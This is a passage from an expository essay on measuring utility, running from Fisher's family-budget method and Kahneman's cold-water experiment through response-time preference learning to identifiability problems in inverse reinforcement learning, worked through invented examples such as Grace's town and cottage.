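Suppose the poorer Oddland family wants a little more food exactly as much as the Evenland family does. A dollar buys only three-quarters as much food in Oddland, so the last dollar the poorer Oddland family spends is worth three-quarters as much to them as it is to the Evenland family. By the same reasoning about housing, a dollar is worth a third as much to the richer Oddland family as to the Evenland family. Fisher can now compare the two Oddland families, who live in the same country on different incomes, and calculate how much less a dollar is worth to the richer one.

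Fisher wanted the result for tax policy. In an example with invented incomes, the poorer Oddland family has $1,000 a year and the richer one has $2,000. A 5 per cent tax takes $50 from the poorer family, which loses about 37.5 units of utility, and $100 from the richer family, which loses about 33.3. To make the sacrifices equal, the richer family would have to pay about 5.6 per cent. Fisher shows that the tax should be progressive whenever the marginal utility of money falls by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income.

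The calculation works only if a family's want for more food depends solely on the food it already has. Rents are high in Oddland, so the poorer family may live in cramped rooms. If this made a little more food 20 per cent more valuable to it than to the Evenland family, its marginal utility of money would be 0.9 instead of 0.75, and we could not detect the error from the two food budgets. Fisher knew that the assumption fails for single goods, since the want for a loaf of bread depends on how much butter and cake there is. He thought such connections would matter much less between the broad categories of food and housing. He worried more about the influence of neighbours, because how much people want a better house probably depends on the houses around them.

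Fisher also had to assume that similar families have similar wants. He asked "by what right" he could treat the same food as equally wanted by two families, and answered that the assumption seems at least reasonable if the families are alike in size and character. Jevons would not have accepted this assumption, since he thought nobody could compare the feelings of different minds.

Fisher published the method without results. He had tried it on American government statistics, and the results supported progressive taxes, but he thought the data needed too much correction to print. Neither he nor the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who was trying to do the same thing, found a group of goods that clearly met the condition of independence.

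If a researcher did find such groups, the method would allow a test of Regnault's kind. The researcher could work out the marginal utility of money at various incomes from food and housing, then again from food and clothing. If the two curves differed, at least one of the assumptions would be false. But matching curves would show only that the results from different purchases are consistent. If families regularly buy things they don't enjoy, both curves could misstate their enjoyment in the same way.

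### Measuring pain while it lasts

Psychologists have tried to measure feelings as they happen. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished in 1997 between decision utility, which people's choices show, and experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. To get the experienced utility of a whole episode, they add up the feeling at every moment:

experienced utility = ∫ *u*(*t*) *dt*,

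where *u*(*t*) is how the person feels at time *t*. If people always chose what they would enjoy most, the two kinds of utility would rank options in the same order.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had already found a case where they do not. The researchers asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water on two occasions. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found painful, but less so. The researchers varied which trial came first and which hand the student used. Each student expected a third trial and chose beforehand which of the first two to repeat.

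Twenty-two of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose the long trial, though anyone trying to minimise total pain would have chosen the short one. The students had rated their discomfort during both trials by turning a dial on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute felt much the same. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the average fell by 2.65. If it fell steadily, the extra time added about 210 units to the total discomfort (30 seconds at an average rating of 7).

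The researchers' conclusion does not require an accurate scale. Even if students used the dial differently from one another, and a reading of 8 was not twice as bad as a reading of 4, the long trial contained more pain than the short one as long as the last half-minute hurt at all. The choice therefore puts the two trials in the opposite order from the dial readings, which is a more serious problem than a difference in amounts.

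Memory seems to explain the choice. On average, the students recalled the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, and their choices correlated strongly with these recollections (0.80) but only weakly with how long they thought each trial had lasted (0.16). Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who noticed little or no relief. Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, in case it had drawn attention to the final moments, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

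The researchers call these choices a mistake. One could defend the students by saying that they wanted a pleasant memory and thought it worth some extra pain, but the researchers reply that no student mentioned this advantage. They also doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water, and I think few readers would disagree.

An earlier study shows why agreement between measures is not enough by itself. Patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and later judged the whole experience. Their discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted these judgements well, but the length of the procedure made no significant difference. The doctor and nurse, who had not seen the patients' ratings, also judged each patient's overall discomfort, and they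 neglected the length too. Someone who compared only the overall judgements might have thought that the doctors and nurses independently confirmed what the patients reported, when all of them had probably made the same error.

### What people expect to make them happier

A student with his hand in cold water has only one thing to care about, but most choices involve more. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about choices such as one between two jobs. The first job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours leave time for only six. The researchers asked participants which job would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose.

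The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce 50 per cent, so expected happiness clearly helps predict choice, and it was the best predictor the researchers measured. But agreement ranged from well below 50 per cent to above 95 per cent, depending on the choice, the people and the wording. It was lowest for choices that students regarded as typical of the important decisions in their lives.

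People who answer both questions may try to look consistent, which would make the agreement too high, or answer carelessly, which would make it too low. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked some people only one of the questions, and gave others the same survey again weeks or months later. The size of the agreement changed, but people's expected happiness still predicted their choices well, and the exceptions still followed a pattern. People chose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make them happier. They also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

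Carelessness would not produce this pattern. Someone who takes the better-paid job may be making a mistake about money, or may want to pay for a child's education and accept being less happy. The UCLA Anderson Review article *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the question of whether scientists who call such choices mistakes have misread what people want. They would have misread the parent. When people's answers to a happiness question differ from their choices, the question may accurately measure something else, unlike a thermometer that reads differently from all the others, which is probably faulty.

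Unlike the cold-water experiment, the survey is also limited to predictions. Nobody in it took either job, so it compares how happy people expect to be with what they expect to choose. If people overestimate how much they would enjoy a higher salary, both answers will contain the same error and the agreement between them will look better than it should.

### How long a choice takes

Marshall treated hesitation between two purchases as evidence that the buyer expected equal pleasure from each. Jevons had also noticed that people hesitate over important choices, and attributed this to changing estimates or to the difficulty of grasping the quantities involved. Modern researchers measure how long people take to decide. If people decide more quickly when one option is much better for them than the other, the difference in utility affects their decision time as well as their choice.

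Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this idea in *Time Will Tell* to deal with inconsistent choices. People often choose differently when they face the same options again, so economists usually assume that utility varies at random around an average. *Time Will Tell* points out that choices then reveal nothing about the average unless we assume something about the random part. Suppose Eve and Finn each choose between coffee and tea on ten mornings.

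| Person | Coffee | Tea | Choices made within one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 6 mornings, 3 seconds each | 4 mornings, 1 second each | 4 for tea |
| Finn | 6 mornings, 1 second each | 4 mornings, 3 seconds each | 6 for coffee |

Eve and Finn look the same until we consider the times. We can then say that Finn prefers coffee on average, because he chooses it more often and prefers it more strongly when he does. Eve also chooses coffee more often, but her preference is stronger when she chooses tea. If her preference for tea on the quick mornings is three times as strong as her preference for coffee on the slow ones, tea has the higher average utility (4 × 3 is more than 6 × 1). If it is 1.2 times as strong, coffee does (4 × 1.2 is less than 6). We can't tell which is true, because we know that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, but not how much faster.

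The general condition is that, by any given moment, the person is at least as likely to have chosen coffee as to have chosen tea. If *p* is the probability of choosing coffee, and *F*(*t*) is the share of the choices of a drink that take no longer than *t*, this means

(1 − *p*) *F*<sub>tea</sub>(*t*) ≤ *p* *F*<sub>coffee</sub>(*t*) for every *t*.

Finn meets the condition for coffee, and Eve does not meet it for either drink. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, if larger differences in utility always lead to faster choices, anyone who meets the condition for coffee has an average utility for coffee at least as high as for the other drink, whatever form the random part takes.

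If the random part is also symmetric, response times can predict choices not yet observed. Suppose someone chooses pie 80 per cent of the time, whether the alternative is soup or salad. The economists look at the fastest quarter of the pie choices in each case (a quarter because 20 / 80 = 0.25). If the slowest of these took two seconds against soup but only one second against salad, soup is closer to pie in utility, so the person should choose soup over salad more often than not. In the published version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) also claim that their predictions are accurate in practice. Such a prediction is a good answer to the charge of circularity because it doesn't use any choices between soup and salad.

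But people can be slow or fast for other reasons. The rule implies that they spend the longest on choices where the options are nearly equal and the decision matters least. That may be right for snacks, but a couple who take months to choose between two houses may be being careful because a mistake would be expensive. Someone who answers at once may be acting on impulse.

### Response times in preference learning

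Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices between options, such as two products or two answers from a chatbot. Since 2024, researchers have begun to use response times as well. Most of them rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person's impression of two options drifts towards the better one at a speed *v*, which is the difference in utility, while random noise makes it fluctuate. The person chooses an option once the impression reaches a threshold, *a*, on that option's side. More cautious people have a higher threshold.

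Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas:

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−2*av*</sup>),

average decision time = (*a* / *v*) tanh(*av*).

Here tanh(*av*) is the probability of choosing the better option minus the probability of choosing the worse one. An example with two invented people shows what the times add.

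| Person | *v* | *a* | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Dan | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 seconds |

Clara has a strong preference and decides quickly, while Dan has a weaker preference and is more careful. From their choices alone, we can infer only the product *av*, which is 1 for both. Dividing the difference between the two choice probabilities by the average response time gives *v* / *a*, which is 1 for Clara and 0.25 for Dan. Multiplying *av* by *v* / *a* gives *v*², so *v* is 1 for Clara and 0.5 for Dan. Jevons could not separate the marginal utility of a good from the marginal utility of money using prices alone, but in this model we can separate the two unknowns by using response times as well as choices.

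Response times are most useful when the choices hardly vary. Most visitors to an online shop skip almost every product, so a program that uses only the choices cannot distinguish mild dislike from strong dislike. How quickly a visitor skips a product may help it do so. In simulations based on three sets of real data, Li and colleagues found that a program using response times made fewer errors in identifying a person's favourite option. When preferences were weak, response times added little but did no harm. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a related method, designed so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the estimated reward.

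Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply the model to groups. Companies that train chatbots often pool the choices of many anonymous people. Suppose two people prefer answer A by 1 unit each, and a third prefers answer B by 5 units. A wins by two votes to one, although B has the higher average utility. The votes do not show that the third person feels more strongly, but a very quick answer might. The researchers prove that choices and response times together recover the average preference as the number of people grows, even if each person makes only one choice. The data sets usually used for this training do not yet record response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar result for programs that must adapt to new people, finding that choices alone are not always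 enough and that response times supply the missing information.

These proofs depend on the model, in which Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold. If the third person clicked on B after a glance only because they were in a hurry, the method would wrongly infer a strong preference. With several choices from the same person, a program could detect that hasty answers are also less consistent, but it cannot do this with one choice each. The researchers tested their method on simulated people and found that it did almost as well as one given the true threshold, while a method that used only choices stayed wrong however much data it had. This shows that the mathematics works when people follow the model, but not whether real people follow it.

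The model also gives everyone the same amount of random noise. If Dan's difference in utility, his threshold and his noise were all a thousand times larger, he would make the same choices at the same moments. So response times would also fail to detect the person Jevons imagined, who feels everything a thousand times more strongly than their neighbour. Averaging utilities across people, as Fisher also wanted to do, still requires an assumption about how their feelings compare.

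### Whether new measures only widen the circle

A critic might say that researchers accept a new measure of utility only when it matches people's choices, so the reasoning is still circular, with an extra step. Fisher's method is open to this objection because it uses only purchases. Response times are partly open to it too. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments on risk and on waiting for money in which people decided faster when the options' utilities were further apart, but the experimenters had estimated those utilities from the same choices, with an assumption about the noise.

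Response times have other support, though. Experimenters found in 1967 that people also take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and nobody needs to infer a number's size from choices. In a 1937 study, people were slower to choose between colours they had rated as similarly attractive. Extending the rule from numbers and colours to jobs or houses requires a further assumption, but experiments could count against it. The dial in the cold-water experiment also has independent support, because the discomfort it recorded fell when the experimenters warmed the water.

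Thermometers had to match people's sense of hot and cold before anyone would trust them, so a measure of utility is not worthless just because it starts out by matching choices. Scientists could later overrule the senses because different thermometers agreed with one another where they disagreed with touch. They could overrule a thermometer in the same way. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C, so a water thermometer gets even the order of temperatures wrong near freezing. Scientists blamed the water because mercury, alcohol and air thermometers all agreed on the order.

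To overrule a choice in this way, researchers would need several measures that all contradict it. In the cold-water experiment, the dial readings suggest that the long trial was worse, but the students' memories and choices both favour it. Timing the choices would probably not help, because a student who clearly remembered the long trial as easier would choose it quickly, and in the drift-diffusion model a quick choice indicates a strong preference. The model measures how strongly a person is drawn to an option, even if a misleading memory is the reason.

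So response times and the dial may both be good instruments and still disagree, because one measures decision utility and the other experienced utility. There is some reason to think that utility comes in these two kinds, whereas physicists had no reason to think that mercury and alcohol responded to two kinds of heat. If it does, what a person wants may depend on which kind we ask about. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add a few minutes of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that patients remember it more favourably. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor described it beforehand, but patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one. The researchers thought there might be no straightforward answer to which preference the doctor should follow.

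## Does observing more situations fix what a person wants?

Unlike dials and response times, which add another kind of evidence to a person's choices, Samuelson's test needs only more choices, made at different prices. A program that infers wants can get equivalent evidence by watching a person in more than one environment, because a reward function that fits everything the person does in one may not fit what they do in another. An observer who already knows the planner, the rule that turns the person's wants into actions, can work out mathematically how far the added observations narrow the set of possible reward functions.

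### Ng and Russell's problem

Computer scientists usually describe a person's surroundings as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the person can be in), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. It also has a reward function and a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much, so the person tries to maximise

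*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

For example, Grace spends each day either in town or at a cottage, and decides each evening whether to stay or travel to the other place. Her reward is 1 for a day in town and 0 for a day at the cottage, and γ is 0.9. If she stays in town for good, her total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If she is at the cottage, the best she can do is go to town that evening, for a total of 9. So she always heads for town and stays there.

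Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observer knows everything about Grace's situation except the rewards, sees what she does in each state, and assumes that she could not have done better. The task is to find the reward functions that would make this true. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's answer as a condition for every action *a*:

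(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward of each state, and *P*<sub>π</sub> and *P*<sub>a</sub> are tables of where the person is likely to go next, under the observed policy and under action *a*. (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* is the total reward the person can expect from each state if they keep to the policy. So the condition is that departing from the policy for one step never increases the total the person can expect from the next state on. Grace meets this condition in town, because staying leads to a total of 10 from the next day on, and travelling leads to 9.

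A reward of zero everywhere also meets the condition for any policy in any environment, since it makes the left-hand side zero. If Grace wanted nothing, she would lose nothing by going to the cottage, staying in town or tossing a coin every evening. Afriat's inequalities would have the same useless solution, with every basket equally good, if economists did not assume that money has some use. They can assume this because most shoppers want more of most goods. Inverse reinforcement learning has no equally general assumption about what people want.

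Ng and Russell dealt with the problem by preferring reward functions under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, and by penalizing large rewards. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but not because of anything about Grace. Unless the penalty is heavy, the program will give town the highest reward it allows and the cottage the lowest, even if Grace only slightly prefers town.

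### Choosing tea 73 per cent of the time

Grace never does anything but the best thing, and few people are so regular. Many programs therefore use the Boltzmann choice rule, under which people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a rationality parameter, β. For a choice between tea and coffee,

probability of tea = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−β(*r*<sub>tea</sub> − *r*<sub>coffee</sub>)</sup>).

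If β is zero, the person chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably they choose whatever has the higher reward.

Suppose someone picks tea 73 per cent of the time. Then β times the difference in reward is the logarithm of 0.73 / 0.27, which is about 1. The observer knows this product but not β or the difference in reward separately.

| Person | β | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee | Chooses tea |
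|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| Jack | 5 | 0.2 | 73% |

Iris much prefers tea but chooses carelessly, while Jack hardly minds which drink he has but chooses carefully, so the two can make the same choices. Multiplying all of Iris's rewards by ten and dividing β, which measures how carefully she chooses, by ten leaves her choices unchanged. The unknown β causes the same problem here as the unknown marginal utility of money caused for Jevons.

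A programmer can set β to 1 and measure Iris's rewards in the resulting unit. This is harmless if Iris is the only person involved. But if the programmer also sets β to 1 for Jack, the program will assign tea the same value for both, and may give the last cup to Jack.

A third drink lets us test whether a single β fits Iris's choices. If she picks tea over water 88 per cent of the time, β times the difference in reward between tea and water is about 2. Tea is then twice as far above water as above coffee, whatever β is, so coffee lies halfway between tea and water. Iris should therefore pick coffee over water 73 per cent of the time. If she picks it only 60 per cent of the time, no set of rewards fits all three figures with a single β.

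The Boltzmann rule also excludes the zero reward, because someone with no preference would choose tea half the time. If Iris had chosen tea every time, the observer would know only that she prefers it. From her lapses, the observer can also infer how much she prefers it, but only if they follow the Boltzmann rule.

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the economists' version people always choose the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that affects their choice. Iris might take coffee on mornings when she has slept badly. In the machine-learning version, people behave as if they valued variety in their own choices, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would. On the economists' reading, Iris was right to have coffee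 on those mornings, and a machine that always brought her tea would serve her badly.

### Many rewards behind one pattern of behaviour

Unlike a choice of drink, Grace's choice also determines where she will be tomorrow. Her behaviour depends on the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. An observer sees only the effect of the sum, so very different reward functions could produce the same behaviour.

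Ng and colleagues described one large family of them in 1999. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), and whenever the person moves from *s* to *s*′, add this to the reward:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Computer scientists call this reward shaping, and it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Suppose Φ is 10 for the cottage and 0 for town.

| What Grace does | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
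|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in town | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Travels from town to the cottage | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Stays at the cottage | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Travels from the cottage to town | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The new function describes a woman who loves setting off for the cottage, slightly dislikes being there and hates leaving. Yet she behaves exactly like Grace. She gains 9 when she sets off. If she comes back the next day, she loses 10, which is worth 9 today because of the discount. If she never comes back, she loses 1 a day from tomorrow on, which is also worth 9 today. The additions cancel out for every plan she could make from town. From the cottage, every plan is worth 10 less than before, so the best plan stays the same. Under the Boltzmann rule, even the probabilities of her actions stay the same, because they depend only on the differences in value between plans.

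Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits a given policy under the Boltzmann rule. The observer may decide in advance how good it is for the person to be in each state, by choosing any value function *v*. Exactly one reward function then reproduces the observed policy π with those values:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state).

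So an observer could decide that Grace would be a hundred times better off at the cottage, and the formula would give rewards under which she still keeps going back to town. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function has *nk* numbers. The policy provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state.

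The simplest choice is to set *v* to zero everywhere. The reward of an action is then the logarithm of how often the person takes it, divided by β. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator that fits behaviour perfectly. Like the utility function that took its values from the price tags, it is circular. It derives Grace's reward for staying in town from the fact that she stays 73 per cent of the time, so it can't explain why she stays.

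Watching her for longer in the same environment would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that even rich data cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for environments with infinitely many states and actions, where the data also do not determine the rewards of actions the person never takes.

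### What a second environment rules out

The shaping in Grace's table cancels out only at a discount rate of 0.9. Suppose the observer also finds Grace's twin, who has the same wants but a discount rate of 0.5, so she is less patient. Under the original rewards, the twin also does best to stay in town, for a total of 2. Under the new rewards, she does best to set off for the cottage and stay there, because she gains 10 at once and the later losses of 1 a day add up to only 1 after discounting. If the twin stays in town, the observer can reject the new rewards, even though they fitted everything Grace did.

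Cao and colleagues prove that two discount rates, or two sets of transition probabilities, are often enough to fix the whole reward function except for an added constant. The constant doesn't affect behaviour, because the person gets it whatever they do. The result requires that adding a constant be the only change to the rewards that counts as shaping in both environments.

The same requirement may leave no reward function that fits both sets of observations. In one environment, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward function, just as any single purchase fits some utility function. With two environments, the observer must match four probabilities, one for each place at each level of patience. The four rewards have only three independent differences, so most combinations of behaviour fit no reward function. The claim that Grace and her twin share one set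 of wants and follow the Boltzmann rule can therefore turn out to be false.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a condition that a computer can easily check, based on the rank of a matrix (the number of independent equations it contains). With *n* states and two environments, the rank must be 2*n* − 1. If the two people differ only in patience, it is enough that the differences in where the actions lead have rank *n* − 1. Grace's case passes because staying and travelling always lead to different places.

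The observer still has to find someone with the same wants but a different discount rate, and know both rates. Fisher needed a similar assumption when he compared families in Oddland and Evenland. Changing the environment is usually easier than changing the person's patience, and Amin and Singh examine what an experimenter could learn that way.

One of their examples is a grid of squares with walls, like a mouse maze. The mouse always takes the shortest route to square X. It may want only X, or it may also like square Y, which lies on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls and the mouse makes a detour through Y, Y has some reward of its own. If the mouse settles at Y when X is 11 steps away and Y is only 4, the experimenter can also compare their rewards. If each step multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8, the seven extra steps reduce the value of X to 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent,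 so Y must have at least 21 per cent of the reward of X.

An experimenter who could set up any environment would need few experiments. Amin and Singh's method first offers choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners, as in a knockout tournament. With 16 states, this finds the best state in four experiments, and four more find the worst. The experimenter then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the subject is indifferent. If a state is as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best, it gets a reward of 0.6. Each experiment halves the range of possible odds, so seven more are enough to measure every state's reward to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

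The scale is set to run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, because the subject's behaviour can't determine a scale. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. A reward of zero for every state also fits the results of every experiment, because a mouse that wanted nothing might happen to act the same way. They therefore require a program to find the right rewards only for subjects who want something.

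Amin and Singh admit that nobody has such complete control over a real subject's environment. In a more realistic simulation, the experimenter could change a grid of 100 squares only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Amin and Singh tried more than a thousand combinations of a single maze and a setting for Ng and Russell's method. Even the best combination misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

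Ordinary life sometimes provides varied situations without an experimenter. Rawat and Rust describe a program that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Each trip has its own destination, traffic and alternative roads, much as each shopping trip has its own prices. The routes the program recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on its developers' measure.

But some wants would stay hidden in any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that observers cannot fully recover a reward function if it depends on a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. For example, office workers who can't control the heating may all wish it were two degrees cooler, but the temperature will be the same whatever they do, so the wish doesn't affect their choices. A program could observe them in a hundred offices and still be unable to infer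 the wish, so it would lack that information if the company later used it to control the heating.

### Choosing one reward by assumption

Observers who have data from only one environment usually add an assumption that picks out a single reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, a rule that selects one of the functions that fit the data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects the function that is best by a least-squares criterion, so it is at least clear what the program is estimating. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward function is simple, for instance that most of its entries are zero.

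Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". Suppose an economist sets Grace's reward for staying put to zero, both in town and at the cottage. The rewards that fit her behaviour are then −9 for travelling to the cottage and 9 for travelling back. These rewards imply that Grace doesn't value being in town but enjoys the trip there. A robot designed to please her could therefore carry her to the cottage in her sleep every time she got home, so that she could enjoy the trip back.

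A more natural assumption is that Grace cares only about where she is, not what she does there. This rules out the functions that the economist and the shaping produced, since both give different rewards for staying and travelling from the same place. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the condition under which this assumption fixes the rewards up to a constant in a single environment, and Grace's case meets it. But the observer supplies the assumption, and if Grace does like train journeys, the program will attribute the effect on her choices to the places at either end.

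### Which ambiguities matter

An observer may not need the exact rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose checking whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If they do, it doesn't matter which one the program learns. They also work out what the program can't determine about the rewards from several kinds of data, even with an unlimited amount of each and a known β.

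| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Choices under the Boltzmann rule in one environment | Shaping, and how a reward divides between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann mistakes | Only the rewards of events that cannot happen |
| The same comparisons without mistakes | The scale, and in some environments everything but the order and sign of the rewards |

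The first two kinds of data are enough if the program only has to find the best policy for the same environment. Shaping changes what a program would report about Grace's feelings, but a robot acting for her in the same town and cottage will still go to the right place.

Even comparisons made without mistakes are not always enough to determine what a person wants, because they may show only the order of her preferences. Suppose Grace ranks a concert above a film and a film above an evening at home. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 3, 1 and 0. Now suppose the concert may be sold out, so if she tries for it she has a 50% chance of ending up at home. Trying is worth 1.5 on average under either set of rewards, so she should see the film under the first set and try for the concert under the second. Her ranking, like ordinal utility, doesn't show which risks are worth taking.

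The remaining ambiguity matters more when the environment changes, and predicting behaviour after a change is often the reason for inferring rewards. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, economists had little evidence of what happened when it was lower. They used buyers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what buyers wanted, and predicted that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well could predict different behaviour under the new taxes.

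Suppose the owner now lets the cottage for one night at a time, so that Grace wakes up in town after a day at the cottage, whatever she does. Under her original rewards, two days in town are worth 1.9, and a day in town followed by a day at the cottage is worth 1. Under the shaped rewards, setting off is worth 10 and the day at the cottage subtracts only 0.9, so a program would wrongly predict that she goes at every opportunity. The error arises because the program attached the shaping to her actions. If it had attached the loss of 10 to leaving the cottage, however she came to leave, the trip would again be worth 1 and the prediction would be right. Ng and colleagues defined shaping this second way, which is why they could prove it harmless in every environment with the same discount rate. But Grace's behaviour before the change fits both versions equally well.

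Skalse and colleagues show that such errors can be arbitrarily large. A cyclist takes a road that is wet half the time, and we infer that the ride has an average reward of 5. The reward could be 10 when the road is dry and 0 when it is wet, 5 in both cases, or −90 when dry and 100 when wet. If the road is now always wet, the reward would be 0, 5 or 100 respectively, and the cyclist's past choices fit all three equally well. For rewards that depend on outcomes, the learned reward function is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old.

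Some environments are better to learn from than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the rewards ambiguous for another. In one of its examples, a program taught in the first of two environments learns rewards that work in both, but one taught only in the second can fail in the first. We would have learned more from the cyclist's choice of road if we had seen it on days when the forecast was certain.

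Researchers can also aim for less than the full reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any rewards that fit two people's behaviour will produce the best policy in a third environment, even though the rewards remain ambiguous. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to games, where one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover a player's exact rewards. The aim is to find rewards that lead the player to respond to opponents approximately as the exact rewards would. Such rewards may be enough for a program to predict the player's next move, but they would not show how much the player minds losing.

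All these results depend on the observer having the right planner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely choose perfectly or follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. If no reward function fits both Grace and her twin, the twins may want different things, the observer may have misjudged their patience, or neither may choose by the Boltzmann rule. An observer who keeps changing the planner until some reward function fits is like the economist who saves a theory by counting Monday's cheese and Tuesday's cheese as different goods. Varied environments narrow down what a person wants, as varied prices narrow down a shopper's utility function, but only if the observer chooses the right planner beforehand.

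## Can behaviour alone separate wants from mistakes?

Kim has vowed to stop at one slice of cake. At a party, the host offers her a second slice, and she eats it. An observer who already knew Kim's planner, the process that turns her wants into choices, could infer something about her wants from this. But an observer who has only her behaviour must infer both her planner and her reward function, and very different combinations of the two fit that behaviour.

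| Account of Kim | Her reward function | Her planner | At the next party | A helpful assistant would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake | Cake ranks above keeping the vow | Takes the best option | Eats a second slice | Order a bigger cake |
| She wants to abstain but is weak | Keeping the vow ranks above cake | Gives in to food within reach | Eats a second slice | Ask the host to clear the cake away |
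| She acts from habit | Neither matters to her | Accepts whatever a host offers | Eats a second slice | Leave the cake where it is |

A baker who supplies parties can use any of these accounts, since they all lead to the same order. Jevons was in a similar position, because he wanted to explain and predict prices, and the price of sugar depends on how much people buy, whether or not they regret it. But an assistant deciding what to do about the cake has to choose between the accounts, and if it chooses wrongly, Kim's later behaviour may not reveal the mistake. An assistant that thinks she wants cake will order a bigger one, and if she is actually weak-willed, she will eat more of it, as the assistant expected.

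The vow seems to favour the second account, but making a vow is also behaviour, and the other accounts can explain it too. Kim may have promised to please her doctor, or because everyone else at the table was promising something. An observer could also find out whether she avoids bakeries, what she says the next morning and what she eats when she is alone. One might expect enough evidence of this kind to settle what she wants.

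### Any want can fit any behaviour

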